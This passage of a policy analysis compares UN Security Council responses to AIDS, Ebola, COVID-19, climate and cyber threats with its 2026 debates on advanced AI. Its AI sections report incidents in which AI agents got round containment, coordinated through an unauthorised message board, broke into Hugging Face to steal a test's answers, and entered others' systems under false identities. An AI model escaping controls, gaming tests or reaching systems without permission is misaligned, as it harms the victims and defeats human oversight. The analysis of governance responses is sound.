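Worsnop argues that WHO's declaration provoked some of the barriers, because it signalled danger while governments faced no penalty for overreacting. There is no sign in the data that the Council's threat finding had the same effect, though in principle it could have, since it was an even stronger warning and governments still faced no penalty. Barriers rose significantly only in the two weeks after WHO's declaration and in the week of 12 October.

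Six months after the vote, many travel restrictions were in force. For *Countries' response to WHO's travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak*, Rhymer and Speare (2016) searched government, travel and news websites in March and April 2015, and wrote to embassies where the information was unclear. They found usable data for 187 states, 58 of which went beyond WHO's advice. Of these 58, 43 refused entry to foreigners who had recently visited a country with widespread Ebola. Most of the others demanded medical certificates or imposed quarantine.

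The list includes four of the fifteen governments that voted for the Council's resolution. Australia, Chad and Rwanda refused entry, and South Korea required quarantine. Australia announced its first visa restrictions on 28 October, less than six weeks after the vote. Colombia and Namibia, which co-sponsored the resolution without being Council members, also refused entry.

The totals of 44 and 58 come from different dates, sources and definitions, so they don't show that restrictions increased. Neither study shows how many governments would have closed their borders without the resolution, and some may have hesitated because of it. But if governments that had sponsored the request were willing to ignore it, it can't have mattered much compared with fear of the disease at home.

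### COVID-19: ceasefires

According to the United Nations, 179 states had endorsed António Guterres's ceasefire appeal by 23 June 2020, about a week before the Council adopted resolution 2532. Some endorsed it only for particular conflicts or reserved the right to fight terrorists. The resolution therefore added few governments to those in favour, and its value depended on whether it could influence the people who were fighting.

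Few had responded by May. ACLED's *Call Unanswered* (2020), by an organisation that collects data on political violence, examined 43 countries with at least 50 violent events that year. In only ten had an armed group or government welcomed the appeal or declared a ceasefire. The results varied a good deal:

- In Colombia, the National Liberation Army declared a one-month ceasefire and took part in only one recorded clash during April. It then refused to make the ceasefire permanent.
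- In the Philippines, the government and communist rebels both declared ceasefires. Fighting dropped for a week and then rose above its earlier level.
- In Cameroon, one separatist group stopped fighting for 14 days, but the largest group refused. Violence had already been falling.
- In Thailand, the main separatist group paused its attacks for several weeks, but its statement did not mention the UN appeal.

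*Pandemic Pauses* (Wise, Badanjak and colleagues, 2021) gives a longer count of 25 ceasefires in 17 countries between March 2020 and March 2021, of which only 12 mentioned COVID-19. Six were agreements between two or more parties. The rest were declared by one side, often with a warning that it would defend itself if attacked. Time limits, where set, were usually 14 to 30 days, although the Council had called for at least 90.

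Several of the ceasefires would probably have happened without a pandemic. In Ukraine, mediators arranged one in July 2020 as part of a series that had begun years earlier. The Taliban and the Afghan government stopped fighting for religious holidays, as they had in 2018. Wise and colleagues could not say whether 2020 produced more ceasefires than a normal year, because no earlier data used the same broad definition.

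The researchers credit resolution 2532 with reviving momentum at first, but found that few new ceasefires or wider peace talks followed that summer. The Council did not meet to discuss carrying out the resolution until 9 September, ten weeks after adopting it, according to the Parliament of Australia's *UN call for global ceasefires amidst COVID-19*. By the time the researchers' tracker had grown to 101 events, prolonged ceasefires were still rare. Most attempts broke down because the other side did not find the offer credible, according to PeaceRep, the research group that now hosts the tracker.

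Total deaths from conflict fell in 2020, which could look like evidence of success. The table uses ACLED figures that Davis published in *Tracking armed conflicts and peace processes*, and Davis cautions that information on deaths is unreliable.

| Region | Change in 2019 | Change in 2020 | Deaths in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | Almost none | Up 41 per cent | 36,750 |
| Middle East and North Africa | Down 31 per cent | Down 36 per cent | 33,683 |
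| Asia and Oceania | Down 2 per cent | Down 47 per cent | 25,785 |
| Americas | Down 6 per cent | Down 14 per cent | 17,349 |
| Europe | Down 56 per cent | Up about fifteenfold, from 480 | 7,304 |
| World | Down 15 per cent | Down 18 per cent | 120,871 |

Deaths fell by 18 per cent in 2020, but they had already fallen by 15 per cent in 2019. Most of the improvement in Asia came from Afghanistan, where ACLED found that Taliban violence began to decline before the pandemic, when the group was nearing an agreement with the United States. In sub-Saharan Africa, where the UN had several of its largest missions, deaths rose by 41 per cent.

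The pandemic may even have encouraged some fighting. The researcher Tobias Ide found that conflict increased during the first wave in India, Iraq, Libya, Pakistan and the Philippines, according to the University of Melbourne's *Coronavirus escalated armed conflicts in several war-torn countries*. Armed groups and governments took advantage of weakened opponents or the lack of international attention. A ceasefire appeal had to work against those incentives, so it might have restrained some violence even where the total rose. The International Crisis Group still judged that the appeal had little effect on violence worldwide, and the figures are consistent with that.

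Even short ceasefires could have been useful if they had let health workers reach patients, but Wise and colleagues found very few with detailed arrangements for this. Armed groups could improve their reputation by announcing a ceasefire, and they risked little by breaking it because monitoring was weak.

### Climate advisers and cyber debates

Most of the evidence on climate change is about UN activity. Mission mandates kept most of their climate wording through 2022, and Security Council Report found that the Climate Security Mechanism took on more work that year, but neither fact shows whether herders and farmers fought less.

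The adviser in Somalia trained officials and helped mediators. A fair evaluation would compare how many disputes those mediators settled, and how long the settlements lasted, with the results of mediators who had no such help. Simply comparing districts would mislead, because a mission is likely to send its adviser where drought and conflict are worst, and such a district could still look more violent than its neighbours even if the adviser did good work.

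The Council's 2011 request for information on climate risks allows a rough before-and-after comparison. UN officials did little in response to it until they had help from the Climate Security Mechanism, which three UN bodies founded in 2018 with voluntary funding from governments. The wording of the request had not changed, so the extra staff and money probably explain why officials then did more.

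Measuring the effect of cyber debates is harder still. Governments conceal many operations, and nobody can count the attacks they considered and then abandoned. The attack on satellite internet in Ukraine came eight months after the Council's first formal debate on cybersecurity, so the debate did not prevent serious attacks, though it may still have had some influence.

The debates made governments' positions easier to find and quote, and gave victims such as Ireland a prominent place to describe the damage. But if a government's conduct changed afterwards, it would be difficult to attribute the change to the Council rather than the Assembly, where the same governments had been negotiating rules for two decades.

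### The price of calling something a security issue

Council attention can also do harm. Elbe (2006), in *Should HIV/AIDS be securitized?*, accepted that presenting AIDS as a security issue could bring more awareness and money. But he feared it would move the response away from civil society and towards military and intelligence organisations, which have the power to override the civil liberties of people with HIV. Governments might help other countries only when it suited their own interests, and might reserve treatment for soldiers and elites. Describing the disease as an overwhelming threat could also make it harder to persuade the public to treat people with HIV normally.

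Poku is more favourable, arguing that the security framing stopped rich countries from regarding AIDS as "merely another major disease of the impoverished world" and so helped to avert a far worse crisis. In *Infectious Diseases, Security and Ethics*, Selgelid and Enemark worry that governments may use security to justify suspending ordinary rights, and that the word "security" will lose its force if used too loosely. They discuss limiting it to fast-spreading pathogens, which would include Ebola and COVID-19 but presumably exclude HIV, which spreads slowly.

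Elbe was partly right about priorities on AIDS. The Council's practical requests concerned soldiers, and the extra American money for testing and prevention went through the Defense Department. African governments that asked for affordable medicine got almost nothing from the Council. But the Council encouraged voluntary and confidential testing, which protected soldiers' rights better than compulsory testing would have. The wider international response also came to focus on treating people in developing countries. If Poku is right that the Council helped cause this, Elbe was too pessimistic about who would benefit.

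The Ebola response gives Elbe's argument more support, though the Council was not responsible for the whole response. Liberia had quarantined West Point, and its security forces had fired on residents, a month before the Council called the outbreak a threat to peace. But the UN mission's planners borrowed heavily from peacekeeping. Lupel and Snyder describe a top-down organisation that at first left out women's groups and affected communities. They also report criticism that the response focused too narrowly on the virus. Health services diverted staff from other diseases, some of which were infecting or killing more people.

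Urgency could have produced the same narrow focus without any talk of security. Military involvement also had advantages that Elbe's argument about AIDS does not account for. In September 2014 aid groups were short of field hospitals, transport and people willing to go. American troops could build treatment centres, and UN peacekeeping missions could lend vehicles. Soldiers have much less to offer against a chronic disease such as AIDS, whose treatment requires years of trust between patients and clinics.

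The travel bans best illustrate Elbe's concern about national interest. Governments agreed that Ebola endangered everyone, then protected themselves in ways that made it harder to help West Africa. During COVID-19, Wise and colleagues warned that governments could use emergency powers to restrict civic freedoms as well as to contain the virus. In both cases national governments made these choices, which the Council had neither ordered nor penalized.

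Elbe's argument applies less directly to cyber operations, because armed forces and intelligence agencies already carry out many of them and defend against them. Council attention could hardly put those agencies in charge of the subject, but it might expose them to questions from diplomats and civilian experts, as happened when the CyberPeace Institute described the harm to civilians at the 2024 debate.

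## Comparing advanced AI with the earlier threats

Council members have debated advanced AI several times, as they have cyber operations, without agreeing a text specifically on either subject. AI also presents a difficulty that none of the five earlier subjects did, because its leading developers are companies in the United States and China, and the two governments best placed to control them can each veto a resolution.

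### How AI reached the Council

The United Kingdom held the first formal meeting on AI on 18 July 2023, and the United States held the second on 19 December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). South Korea made the third, an open debate on 24 September 2025, its signature event, according to Security Council Report's preview, *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Members also hosted Arria-formula meetings on AI and disinformation in December 2023 and on using AI for peace and security in April 2025. Permanent members called three of the first four formal meetings on AI.

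France called the fourth meeting for 23 September 2026, during its Council presidency and the General Assembly's annual gathering of leaders. It was the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including a possible loss of human control, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an analysis from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting.

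Barrot later gave his reasons in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026). Between 9 and 13 July, models from the American company OpenAI had got round the barriers meant to keep them off the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a Franco-American platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Several versions of Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic, had also entered a company's systems without permission and tried to release malicious code under false identities. Barrot thought it naive to assume that governments knew about every such incident.

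The Council heard briefings from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, and from Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI.

On 24 November the Council held an open debate on resolving conflicts during rapid technological change. Xinhua reported that Secretary-General António Guterres asked for common baselines for the most advanced systems, with independent oversight, and said the Council had "a special duty" to stop competition over technology from destabilising peace. According to Global Issues, the Council members' new informal expert group on technology had met for the first time six days earlier.

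AI therefore belongs at level 1, discussion. The Council has held its meetings on AI under the umbrella item "Maintenance of international peace and security", and AI has no item of its own. The presidential statement of October 2024 concerned scientific developments in general. According to the Stimson Center, Slovenia, Denmark, France and Greece issued a joint statement on AI on 31 December 2025, but a statement by four members does not represent the Council as a whole.

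The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* argues that a new agenda item would need more consensus among the permanent members than now exists. This is a political judgement rather than a legal one, because nine members could add an item over a permanent member's objection. The Council would then have a place to discuss AI regularly, but no better chance of agreeing on a text.

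### What governments said in September 2026

France argued that AI makes it easier to obtain cyber, biological and chemical knowledge that has both peaceful and harmful uses. The Council already deals with biological and chemical weapons, and the Center on International Cooperation notes that France's reasoning would place AI within the Council's responsibilities. Jamaica made a similar argument in 2000, when it linked AIDS to peacekeeping.

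But the dual-use argument covers only part of what prompted the meeting. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models did not result from a terrorist asking them for forbidden knowledge. Barrot also argued more broadly that the ability to understand and control AI had to keep pace with its capabilities, according to the Xinhua report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026). He urged governments to agree common rules within the UN and set up a global mechanism for governing AI. The British foreign secretary asked for more openness from AI companies and better preparation for accidents.

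The United States opposed this. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and that rapid progress was no reason to pause. President Donald Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", a position that *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts even with that of China's leader, Xi Jinping. The American delegate had been blunter in the 2025 debate, dismissing "so-called 'existential risks'" as a danger to progress, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*.

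Kratsios rejected governance, though, but not all cooperation. The Center on International Cooperation also describes a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. The United States had convened the Council's December 2024 meeting on AI, under a different US president.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called AI the common wealth of all humanity and wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing it, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). Fu called for developing countries to have a greater say and criticised exclusive technology blocs that force countries to choose sides. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) adds that he warned against "digital hegemony". These were fairly clear criticisms of the United States. But Fu wanted the UN to lead, not the Security Council specifically, and he also promoted an intergovernmental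 AI organisation that China had helped to found in Shanghai. China could therefore oppose a Council resolution without contradicting the speech.

Russia's deputy ambassador said that people had to keep control of AI but that each state should choose its own controls. The deputy ambassador also said that any international dialogue should be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus. Under a consensus rule, Russia or any other participant could block an agreement, even in a forum without a veto. According to Security Council Report, Russia had already worried that Council work on AI might pre-empt talks elsewhere on cyber operations and autonomous weapons.

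Liberia's ambassador made the broadest claim, saying that "any technology that impacts war-fighting, sovereignty, and geopolitical stability" was the Council's business. That standard would also cover satellites, semiconductors and perhaps social media, so it is likely to alarm governments that already complain of encroachment by the Council.

A draft resolution calling for international rules would probably meet both American and Russian opposition, and either government could veto it. Some supporters of such rules are looking outside the Council. *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* (Hallas, 2026) reports that twenty countries, including Canada and Germany but not the United States, called for the body two days before the Council met.

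### AI and the five earlier cases

The table compares AI with the earlier subjects on nine features that made Council agreement or action easier or harder.

| Feature | HIV/AIDS | Ebola, 2014 | COVID-19 | Climate change | Cyber operations | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible emergency | Partly: many deaths, over years | Yes: cases doubling every three weeks | Yes: a pandemic | Rarely: mostly gradual harm | Sometimes: hospitals disrupted | Partly: break-ins with little visible damage |
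| Identifiable place | Mainly Africa | Three neighbouring countries | No: worldwide | Partly: Lake Chad, the Sahel | Partly: victims known, attackers often hidden | No: agents can act across borders |
| Consenting victim state | Several, with different priorities | Yes: three presidents asked for help | No single one: all were affected | Yes: Pacific islands | Rarely: Lebanon asked, Georgia held back | None known to have asked |
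| Accused party | None | None | China, by the United States | Large emitters | Usually a state, often a permanent member | So far, American companies |
| Permanent members' stake | Low: the text bound nobody | Low: all wanted containment | High: blame and sanctions | High: emissions and money | High: their own operations | Very high: commercial and military advantage |
| Private ownership | Drug patents | Airlines and shipping | Vaccine patents | Many polluting industries | Much of the infrastructure | The leading systems themselves |
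| Rival UN forum | UNAIDS and the Assembly | WHO | WHO | The climate convention | The Assembly's cyber talks | A new panel and dialogue; weapons talks in Geneva |
| Agreed science | On the disease, not its link to war | On the disease; instability partly a forecast | On the virus, less on conflict | On warming; partly on conflict | On methods; culprits disputed | On recent incidents, not on how far control could fail |
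| Remedies the Council could order | Peacekeeper training | Mission tasks; in theory, open borders | Ceasefires | Mission tasks and reports | Sanctions on hackers | Sanctions and weapons controls; no reliable fix for loss of control |

Australia is the closest AI has come to producing a victim state. *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (Reuters, 2026) reports that, while the Council was meeting, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told journalists an OpenAI agent had infiltrated an Australian government website in June. There is no sign that Australia asked the Council to act. Unlike the West African governments in 2014, it did not depend on foreign help, and it could complain directly to the company and to an allied government. Hugging Face is partly French, which may have made the July incident harder for France to ignore.

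Most of the forums that compete with the Security Council over AI are new. The General Assembly has set up a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel, which reports each year to a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to all countries. Neither body can impose rules, so governments have less reason to say that another forum is already dealing with the subject than they had with climate change, which has its own treaty. But the United States objects to global governance of AI in any forum, so the Council could not meet that objection by deferring to the Assembly in a preamble, as it did on AIDS.

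The scientific panel gives members evidence they lacked in 2000. As the General Assembly session opened, the panel described how OpenAI's agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board before attacking Hugging Face. But the Center on International Cooperation points out that the Council has no systematic way to draw on such work. Bengio spoke in September because France, as Council President, invited him, and another President might not have him speak.

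### Misuse by criminals and terrorists

Misuse means deliberately using AI to do harm, for example to design a biological weapon or attack a power grid. The nearest precedents are the Council's resolutions on terrorism and on weapons of mass destruction, which imposed binding duties on every state. Members could agree on these resolutions partly because the targets were non-state groups that no government on the Council wanted to defend.

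The September speeches suggest some of this agreement could extend to AI. Fu called for firm action against terrorists, extremists and transnational criminals who abuse it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Resolution 1540 arguably covers much of this already, since a state's duty to keep biological weapons from non-state groups applies whatever tools those groups use.

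Governments would find it harder to agree on prevention. If the danger is that AI spreads dangerous knowledge, an obvious response is to restrict who can use the most capable models. China and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face instead want more open-source development, in which developers publish their models for others to run and change. Delangue told the Council that the greatest risk was an "asymmetry of powerful AI" between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. Restrictions can hinder defenders as well as attackers. His company had relied on a Chinese model against OpenAI's agents because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools.

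Many developing countries would also see access controls as another way of keeping a technology from them. In the 2025 debate, Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism", and Algeria's foreign minister said that Africa had 18 per cent of the world's population but 1 per cent of its capacity to store and process data. African governments had made similar complaints about AIDS drugs and vaccine patents. The comparison is imperfect, because wider access to medicine would not have helped anyone build a weapon, but a sponsor that offers only restrictions can expect the same resentment.

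### Military use by states

Military AI is the easiest of these subjects to connect with the Council's ordinary work, because armed forces are already using it in wars on the Council's agenda. In the 2025 debate, Slovenia's president called Gaza, Sudan and Ukraine "testing grounds" for new military technology. Pakistan's defence minister said that his country's recent conflict with India was the first in which one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous munitions against another. He also said that AI shortens the time for decisions and leaves less room for diplomacy.

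It is probably also the hardest to restrict. The closest precedent is cyber operations, where the permanent members had their own capabilities to protect. The Center on International Cooperation expects them to resist regulating military AI for the same reason. Some have publicly supported human control, however. Fu wanted humans always to keep the final decision, and France has endorsed a declaration on human control over AI-enabled weapons. But governments that support human control in principle may still disagree about how much time and information a person needs before approving a target that a computer has selected.

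Governments have made limited progress elsewhere. An expert group on autonomous weapons has existed since 2016 under a treaty on conventional weapons. In December 2024 the General Assembly affirmed that international law applies fully to military AI. Council members could not jointly say as much about cyber operations in 2021. Guterres had asked for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, but in November about 100 countries tried and failed to start negotiations on one, according to Global Issues.

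Either side in the Council could cite this failure. Supporters of Council involvement can say that the specialised forum is deadlocked, while opponents can reply that governments that disagree in Geneva will also disagree in New York. The opponents' case is stronger on general rules, because the Council adds a veto to the disagreement, than on a particular war, where members might deal with AI-enabled strikes on civilians as they would with any others.

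### Loss of control

Loss of control means people can no longer reliably stop or correct an AI system that acts against their intentions. It somewhat resembles an epidemic, in that no government wants it and a country's own precautions may not protect that country. Bengio told the Council that loss of control was a threat "none can contain alone".

The comparison with Ebola works less well for the cause of the threat, because nobody made the virus, whereas companies build AI and decide when to release it. Bengio rejected the companies' argument that competition prevents them from slowing down. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," he said, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Council could therefore, at least in theory, impose sanctions on an AI developer, but the developer's government would then have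 a reason to defend it.

There is little doubt that developers have failed to contain their AI systems. This conclusion is limited, but the evidence for it is better than it was for the claim that AIDS causes war. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents over five days. OpenAI confirmed that its agents were also involved in an earlier incident in May, and Anthropic reported four cases in which its models had reached other organisations' real systems during tests. Bengio said that independent experts had validated the evidence, and that the agents' actions "would be crimes if committed by a human".

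None of this establishes that people could lose control of AI permanently, or on a scale that threatens peace. Hugging Face, the victim in July, managed to defend itself, and Delangue, who heads the company, cautioned against science-fiction imagery and against letting fear drive decisions. Amodei warned that AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole" if people managed it poorly. That conditional warning resembles the Council's cautious wording on AIDS in 2000. The evidence on AI would support such wording better than a threat finding like the one on Ebola.

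As with climate change, Council members would be acting on a forecast that experts broadly take seriously but cannot make precise. But they have less time to wait for better evidence, because AI capabilities are changing much faster than the climate.

Loss of control also differs from the health emergencies in what the Council could usefully request. Against Ebola, it could ask for things that doctors already knew how to use, such as field hospitals, but Bengio said that AI companies had no convincing technical solution to the risks they admit. Bengio, Amodei and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, all asked for shared systems to report AI incidents, and Altman and Amodei also wanted common standards for testing models. Reporting and testing could help governments notice a dangerous system earlier, but engineers would still have to work out how to make it safe.

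### The companies and their governments

In the earlier cases, private companies mattered mostly because they owned things the response needed, such as aircraft, vaccines or computer networks. With AI, a few companies create the hazard, hold much of the evidence about it and employ many of the people who might fix it. Guterres told the General Assembly that there was "an extraordinary transfer of power away from governments" to a handful of companies and individuals (Hendrix, 2026, *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*).

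The Council can invite these companies to speak but usually relies on governments to regulate them, which for the leading developers means the United States and China. Climate change is the closest parallel, since some of the largest emitters are also permanent members. But emissions come from almost every country, and other countries can cut their own without American or Chinese consent. With AI, other governments can regulate the systems sold or used on their territory but have little control over what a laboratory in California builds and tests.

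In 2014 the victims asked for help and their governments supported the request. At the September 2026 meeting, the request for international standards came from the heads of two companies whose systems had caused the incidents. Altman said that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone," but the companies' own government told the Council that it did not want global governance.

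The companies' support should be treated with some caution. Bengio acknowledged that many people suspect their warnings are a marketing stunt, and large firms may find common standards easier to meet than smaller rivals would. Still, their proposals were specific enough for governments to test. If the American government opposes an incident-reporting system that OpenAI and Anthropic have requested, it can't easily say it is protecting them from foreign regulators.

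Governments also depend on the companies to tell them about incidents. Australia found out about the June breach only months later, according to The News International. Under the International Health Regulations, a state must notify WHO of an outbreak that may become an international emergency. No comparable treaty exists for AI incidents, so the Council could be slow to learn of them.

### Harm that moves faster than the Council

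Altman warned the Council that AI might move "so fast that people can no longer follow" events. In the July incident, for example, OpenAI's agents averaged more than two actions a minute for five days. The Council's fastest response to any of the five earlier subjects was the Ebola resolution, which went to a vote nine days after the American proposal. The Council's meeting on AI came more than ten weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion ended.

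The Council can meet at short notice, but a meeting is useful only if members know what they are dealing with. An AI agent that attacks a foreign ministry may have acted on the orders of a government or a criminal, or without orders from anyone. The last possibility makes cyberattacks even harder to attribute, because investigators could correctly trace an intrusion to an American company and still wrongly conclude that the United States intended it. Australia, an American ally, disclosed its breach at a press conference, but China or Russia might well have reacted differently to the same intrusion. In such a case, the Council could be more useful for preventing retaliation between governments than for stopping the software.

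Some harm from AI would come more slowly. Someone who used a model to design a pathogen would still need time to make it, and an outbreak would then take time to spread. Council members would have days or weeks to respond, and could reuse the wording they adopted for Ebola and COVID-19.

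## Choosing a realistic Council step on advanced AI

The most realistic step the Council could take on advanced AI is to add a few words about it to the sanctions, counter-terrorism and peacekeeping texts that it already renews. If AI caused an emergency and the affected governments asked for help, the Council might do more, and quickly. A general resolution on loss of control over AI would almost certainly fail at present, because the United States rejects global governance of AI and Russia wants each state to choose its own controls.

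### Five questions for a sponsor

Before circulating a draft, a sponsor needs to know who will ask for the Council's help, how the problem affects peace and security, which text to seek, who can block it, and what would count as success. The table lists the answers for three cases, two of them hypothetical.

| | Damage to hospitals (hypothetical) | Resolution on loss of control (hypothetical) | AI wording in existing texts |
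|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent | Ebola, 2014 | Climate change, 2021 | HIV/AIDS, 2000, and climate wording in mandates |
| Who asks? | The affected governments | A coalition of worried states | A penholder or another Council member |
| Link to peace | Deaths in several countries, and possible retaliation against the wrong state | A forecast that people may be unable to stop a dangerous system | Armed groups under UN sanctions already use AI |
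| Text | Resolution on one emergency | General resolution | A sentence in a renewal or statement |
| Consent needed | Nine votes and no veto | Nine votes and no veto | The same for a renewal; all fifteen members for a presidential statement |
| Likeliest to block it | A permanent member whose companies or hackers are involved | The United States and Russia | The United States, especially as penholder |
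| Success | Hospitals reopen and nobody retaliates | Developers disclose incidents they would have kept private | Missions and investigators catch more AI-enabled abuse |

A sponsor should first decide what would count as success. Nobody could show that the HIV training requested in 2000 had worked, because the UN had no figures from before it began. A government that wants AI companies to report more incidents should find out how many they report now. The choice of text also depends on the aim. If a government mainly wants UN missions to spot forged recordings of their commanders, a sentence in a mandate is enough, and a general resolution would only add risk.

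### What all fifteen members have accepted

The presidential statement on science of 21 October 2024 is the Council's broadest agreed text on technology. Its main commitment is "to take into account scientific advances more systematically, where appropriate", within the Council's mandate and only as far as those advances affect peace and security.

Negotiators had removed most of the practical content by then, according to Security Council Report. Earlier drafts encouraged the Secretary-General to cover scientific advances in his reports on particular countries, and mentioned expert advice and partnerships with scientists. Negotiators also cut a passage on peace operations, early warning and conflict prevention at one member's request. They dropped the word "anticipate" too, which had extended the text from noticing harm to preventing it. A sponsor can cite the 2024 statement to show that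 technology is a proper subject for the Council, but not to show that members want action on it.

The presidential statement on terrorism of 11 September 2026 is narrower but more direct. Xinhua's *UN Security Council voices concern over evolving nature of terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that members expressed deep concern about terrorists' growing use of new technologies, singled out the internet and drones, and called for cooperation against such use. Xinhua's summary does not mention AI. Prokerala's *UNSC calls for new strategies to counter terrorists using AI, drones* quotes wording that does, but attributes it to a "press statement". A sponsor should check the official text before claiming that all fifteen members have agreed to name AI.

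Council members have agreed on statements about terrorism at least three times in four years. They adopted one in December 2022 under India's presidency, one in January 2025 on Algeria's proposal, according to Security Council Report, and another in September, which Global Issues wrongly described as the Council's first on terrorism in five years. In the 2022 statement, members welcomed a declaration on terrorists' use of emerging technologies and asked the Counter-Terrorism Committee to consider non-binding guiding principles, ThePrint reported. The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, said in September that condemning terrorism "remains one of those few things we all do together".

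### Hypothetical case: AI-enabled damage to hospitals

Suppose AI agents spread through hospital networks in four countries within a few days and lock patient records. Patients die, and the health ministries can't restore the systems alone. The four governments write to the Council asking for help, much as three West African presidents wrote to the Secretary-General in 2014. The Council would then have affected governments that want its involvement, which it has lacked on AI so far.

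A Council member could raise the attacks on the first day under "any other business", which by custom needs nobody's consent. UN officials can also ask for an item to be raised this way. In October 2023 Brazil, as President, arranged it for two officials who wanted to brief members on the UN's difficult withdrawal from Mali. If one of the four governments had already accused another state, Security Council Report suggests an informal interactive dialogue, where officials from both states could speak to members in private.

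A public meeting would need nine votes if a member objected. Members would struggle to call the subject new, since in November 2024 they discussed ransomware attacks on hospitals under the heading "Threats to international peace and security".

The sponsor could then model a resolution on the Council's 2014 Ebola resolution. The Council would find that the extent of these particular attacks threatened peace. It would call on states to send engineers and on technology companies to preserve their records and share them with investigators, without blaming anyone or imposing binding obligations. If members objected to calling the attacks a threat to peace, the sponsor could instead use "likely to endanger", the Council's phrase for COVID-19 in 2020, without changing the resolution's practical effect.

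The draft would need nine votes and no veto, and three permanent members would decide its fate:

- **China** called hospital ransomware too technical for the Council in 2024, but no victim was asking for a resolution then. It voted for the Ebola finding when victims did ask.
- **Russia** distrusts accusations about cyberattacks. But after the explosions in Lebanon in 2024, it recommended the General Assembly's directory of contacts and urged states to answer Lebanese requests promptly. It would have difficulty opposing a draft that repeated this advice.
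- **The United States** would look closely at the appeal to companies, particularly if the agents ran on an American model. The sponsor could address developers as a group, as the Council addressed airlines in 2014.

Whether the resolution passes would depend more on who carried out the attacks than on how it is worded. It would have a good chance if the attackers were criminals with no state backing. If the evidence pointed to hackers working for a permanent member, the sponsor would probably have to settle for a meeting.

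Even if the Council moved as fast as it did in 2014, the vote would come about nine days after the proposal, and hospitals would need engineers within hours. In the first week, hospitals would gain more from secure channels for sharing newly discovered weaknesses than from a resolution. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed such channels to the Council in September, among other ideas, Xinhua reported. They would link governments, technical experts and the operators of critical infrastructure, and setting them up needs no Council vote. A resolution would be more useful afterwards, for raising money and for discouraging a government from retaliating before investigators had finished.

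### Hypothetical case: a general resolution on loss of control

France and several of the countries that want a global oversight body could instead propose a resolution on loss of control. They could build it around the incident reporting and testing standards that speakers proposed to the Council in September, and add Yoshua Bengio's idea of a common definition of AI incidents. According to Stanciuc, Bengio also called for governments to license frontier AI, but a sponsor hoping for American consent would have to leave that out. The sponsors could borrow the Council's sentence on AIDS for the preamble, that the danger "if unchecked, may pose a risk".

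Supporters of a Council step on AI would first need nine votes, which are not assured. The Stimson Center reports that three of the 2026 members, France, Denmark and Greece, had signed a joint statement urging Council members to "anticipate, assess and address" AI risks. The United Kingdom wants companies to be more open, Somalia has asked for regular monitoring of AI threats, and Liberia considers AI a matter for the Council. That makes six likely supporters, three of whom (Denmark, Greece and Somalia) leave the Council on 31 December 2026.

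The vetoes are the bigger problem. In 2021 the sponsors of the climate resolution could hope that Russia would not want to cast the only veto. On AI, two permanent members object for different reasons, so a concession to one may not help with the other. Removing international standards from the draft might satisfy the United States. But Russia wants intergovernmental talks based on consensus, and in 2025 it questioned whether AI as a broad theme fell within the Council's mandate. A draft that met both sets of objections would look much like the 2024 statement on science. China could abstain, as it did on climate change, or vote in favour, since it wants the UN to lead on AI, but neither would prevent a US or Russian veto.

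The sponsors would do better to keep their draft in reserve and seek a recommendation from the General Assembly, where nobody has a veto. Forcing a Council vote would produce a public list of supporters, and the sponsors could fairly argue that AI is moving too fast to wait for another American administration in 2029. But an American veto would not slow AI development, and it would commit the United States more firmly against any text. A later president might take a different view, as has happened on climate change.

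Even if the rest of the draft fails, the Council might still agree to ask governments to notify any state whose systems an AI agent has entered. Australia learned of the June 2026 breach only months later. The request would still need American consent, but it need not include any standards for building AI, so the United States would find it harder to describe as global governance.

### Adding AI to sanctions, counter-terrorism and peacekeeping texts

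This approach can rely on cases that have already been reported. Investigators who monitor the sanctions on Islamic State and Al-Qaida reported that Al-Shabaab, an armed group in Somalia, used AI to translate its messages into several languages. They also found that Islamic State had experimented with AI-generated documents to get past identity checks and had circulated advice on using ChatGPT without detection. In August 2026 a senior UN official told the Council that terrorist groups were exploiting advances in AI, according to the United Nations. These uses are mostly modest, but the Council already treats these groups as a threat to peace, so a sponsor does not have to prove that AI itself is one.

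The wording has been moving in this direction. When the Council renewed these sanctions in 2021, it expressed concern about terrorists' use of information and communications technologies. In resolution 2734, of June 2024, it added "other new and emerging technologies". Naming AI at the next renewal would be a small change. The Council could go a little further by confirming that the freeze on these groups' assets covers paid access to AI models, as it did for internet hosting in 2015. Governments would then have to ensure that companies under their jurisdiction complied. This would give the Council a binding rule on AI services without a new general resolution.

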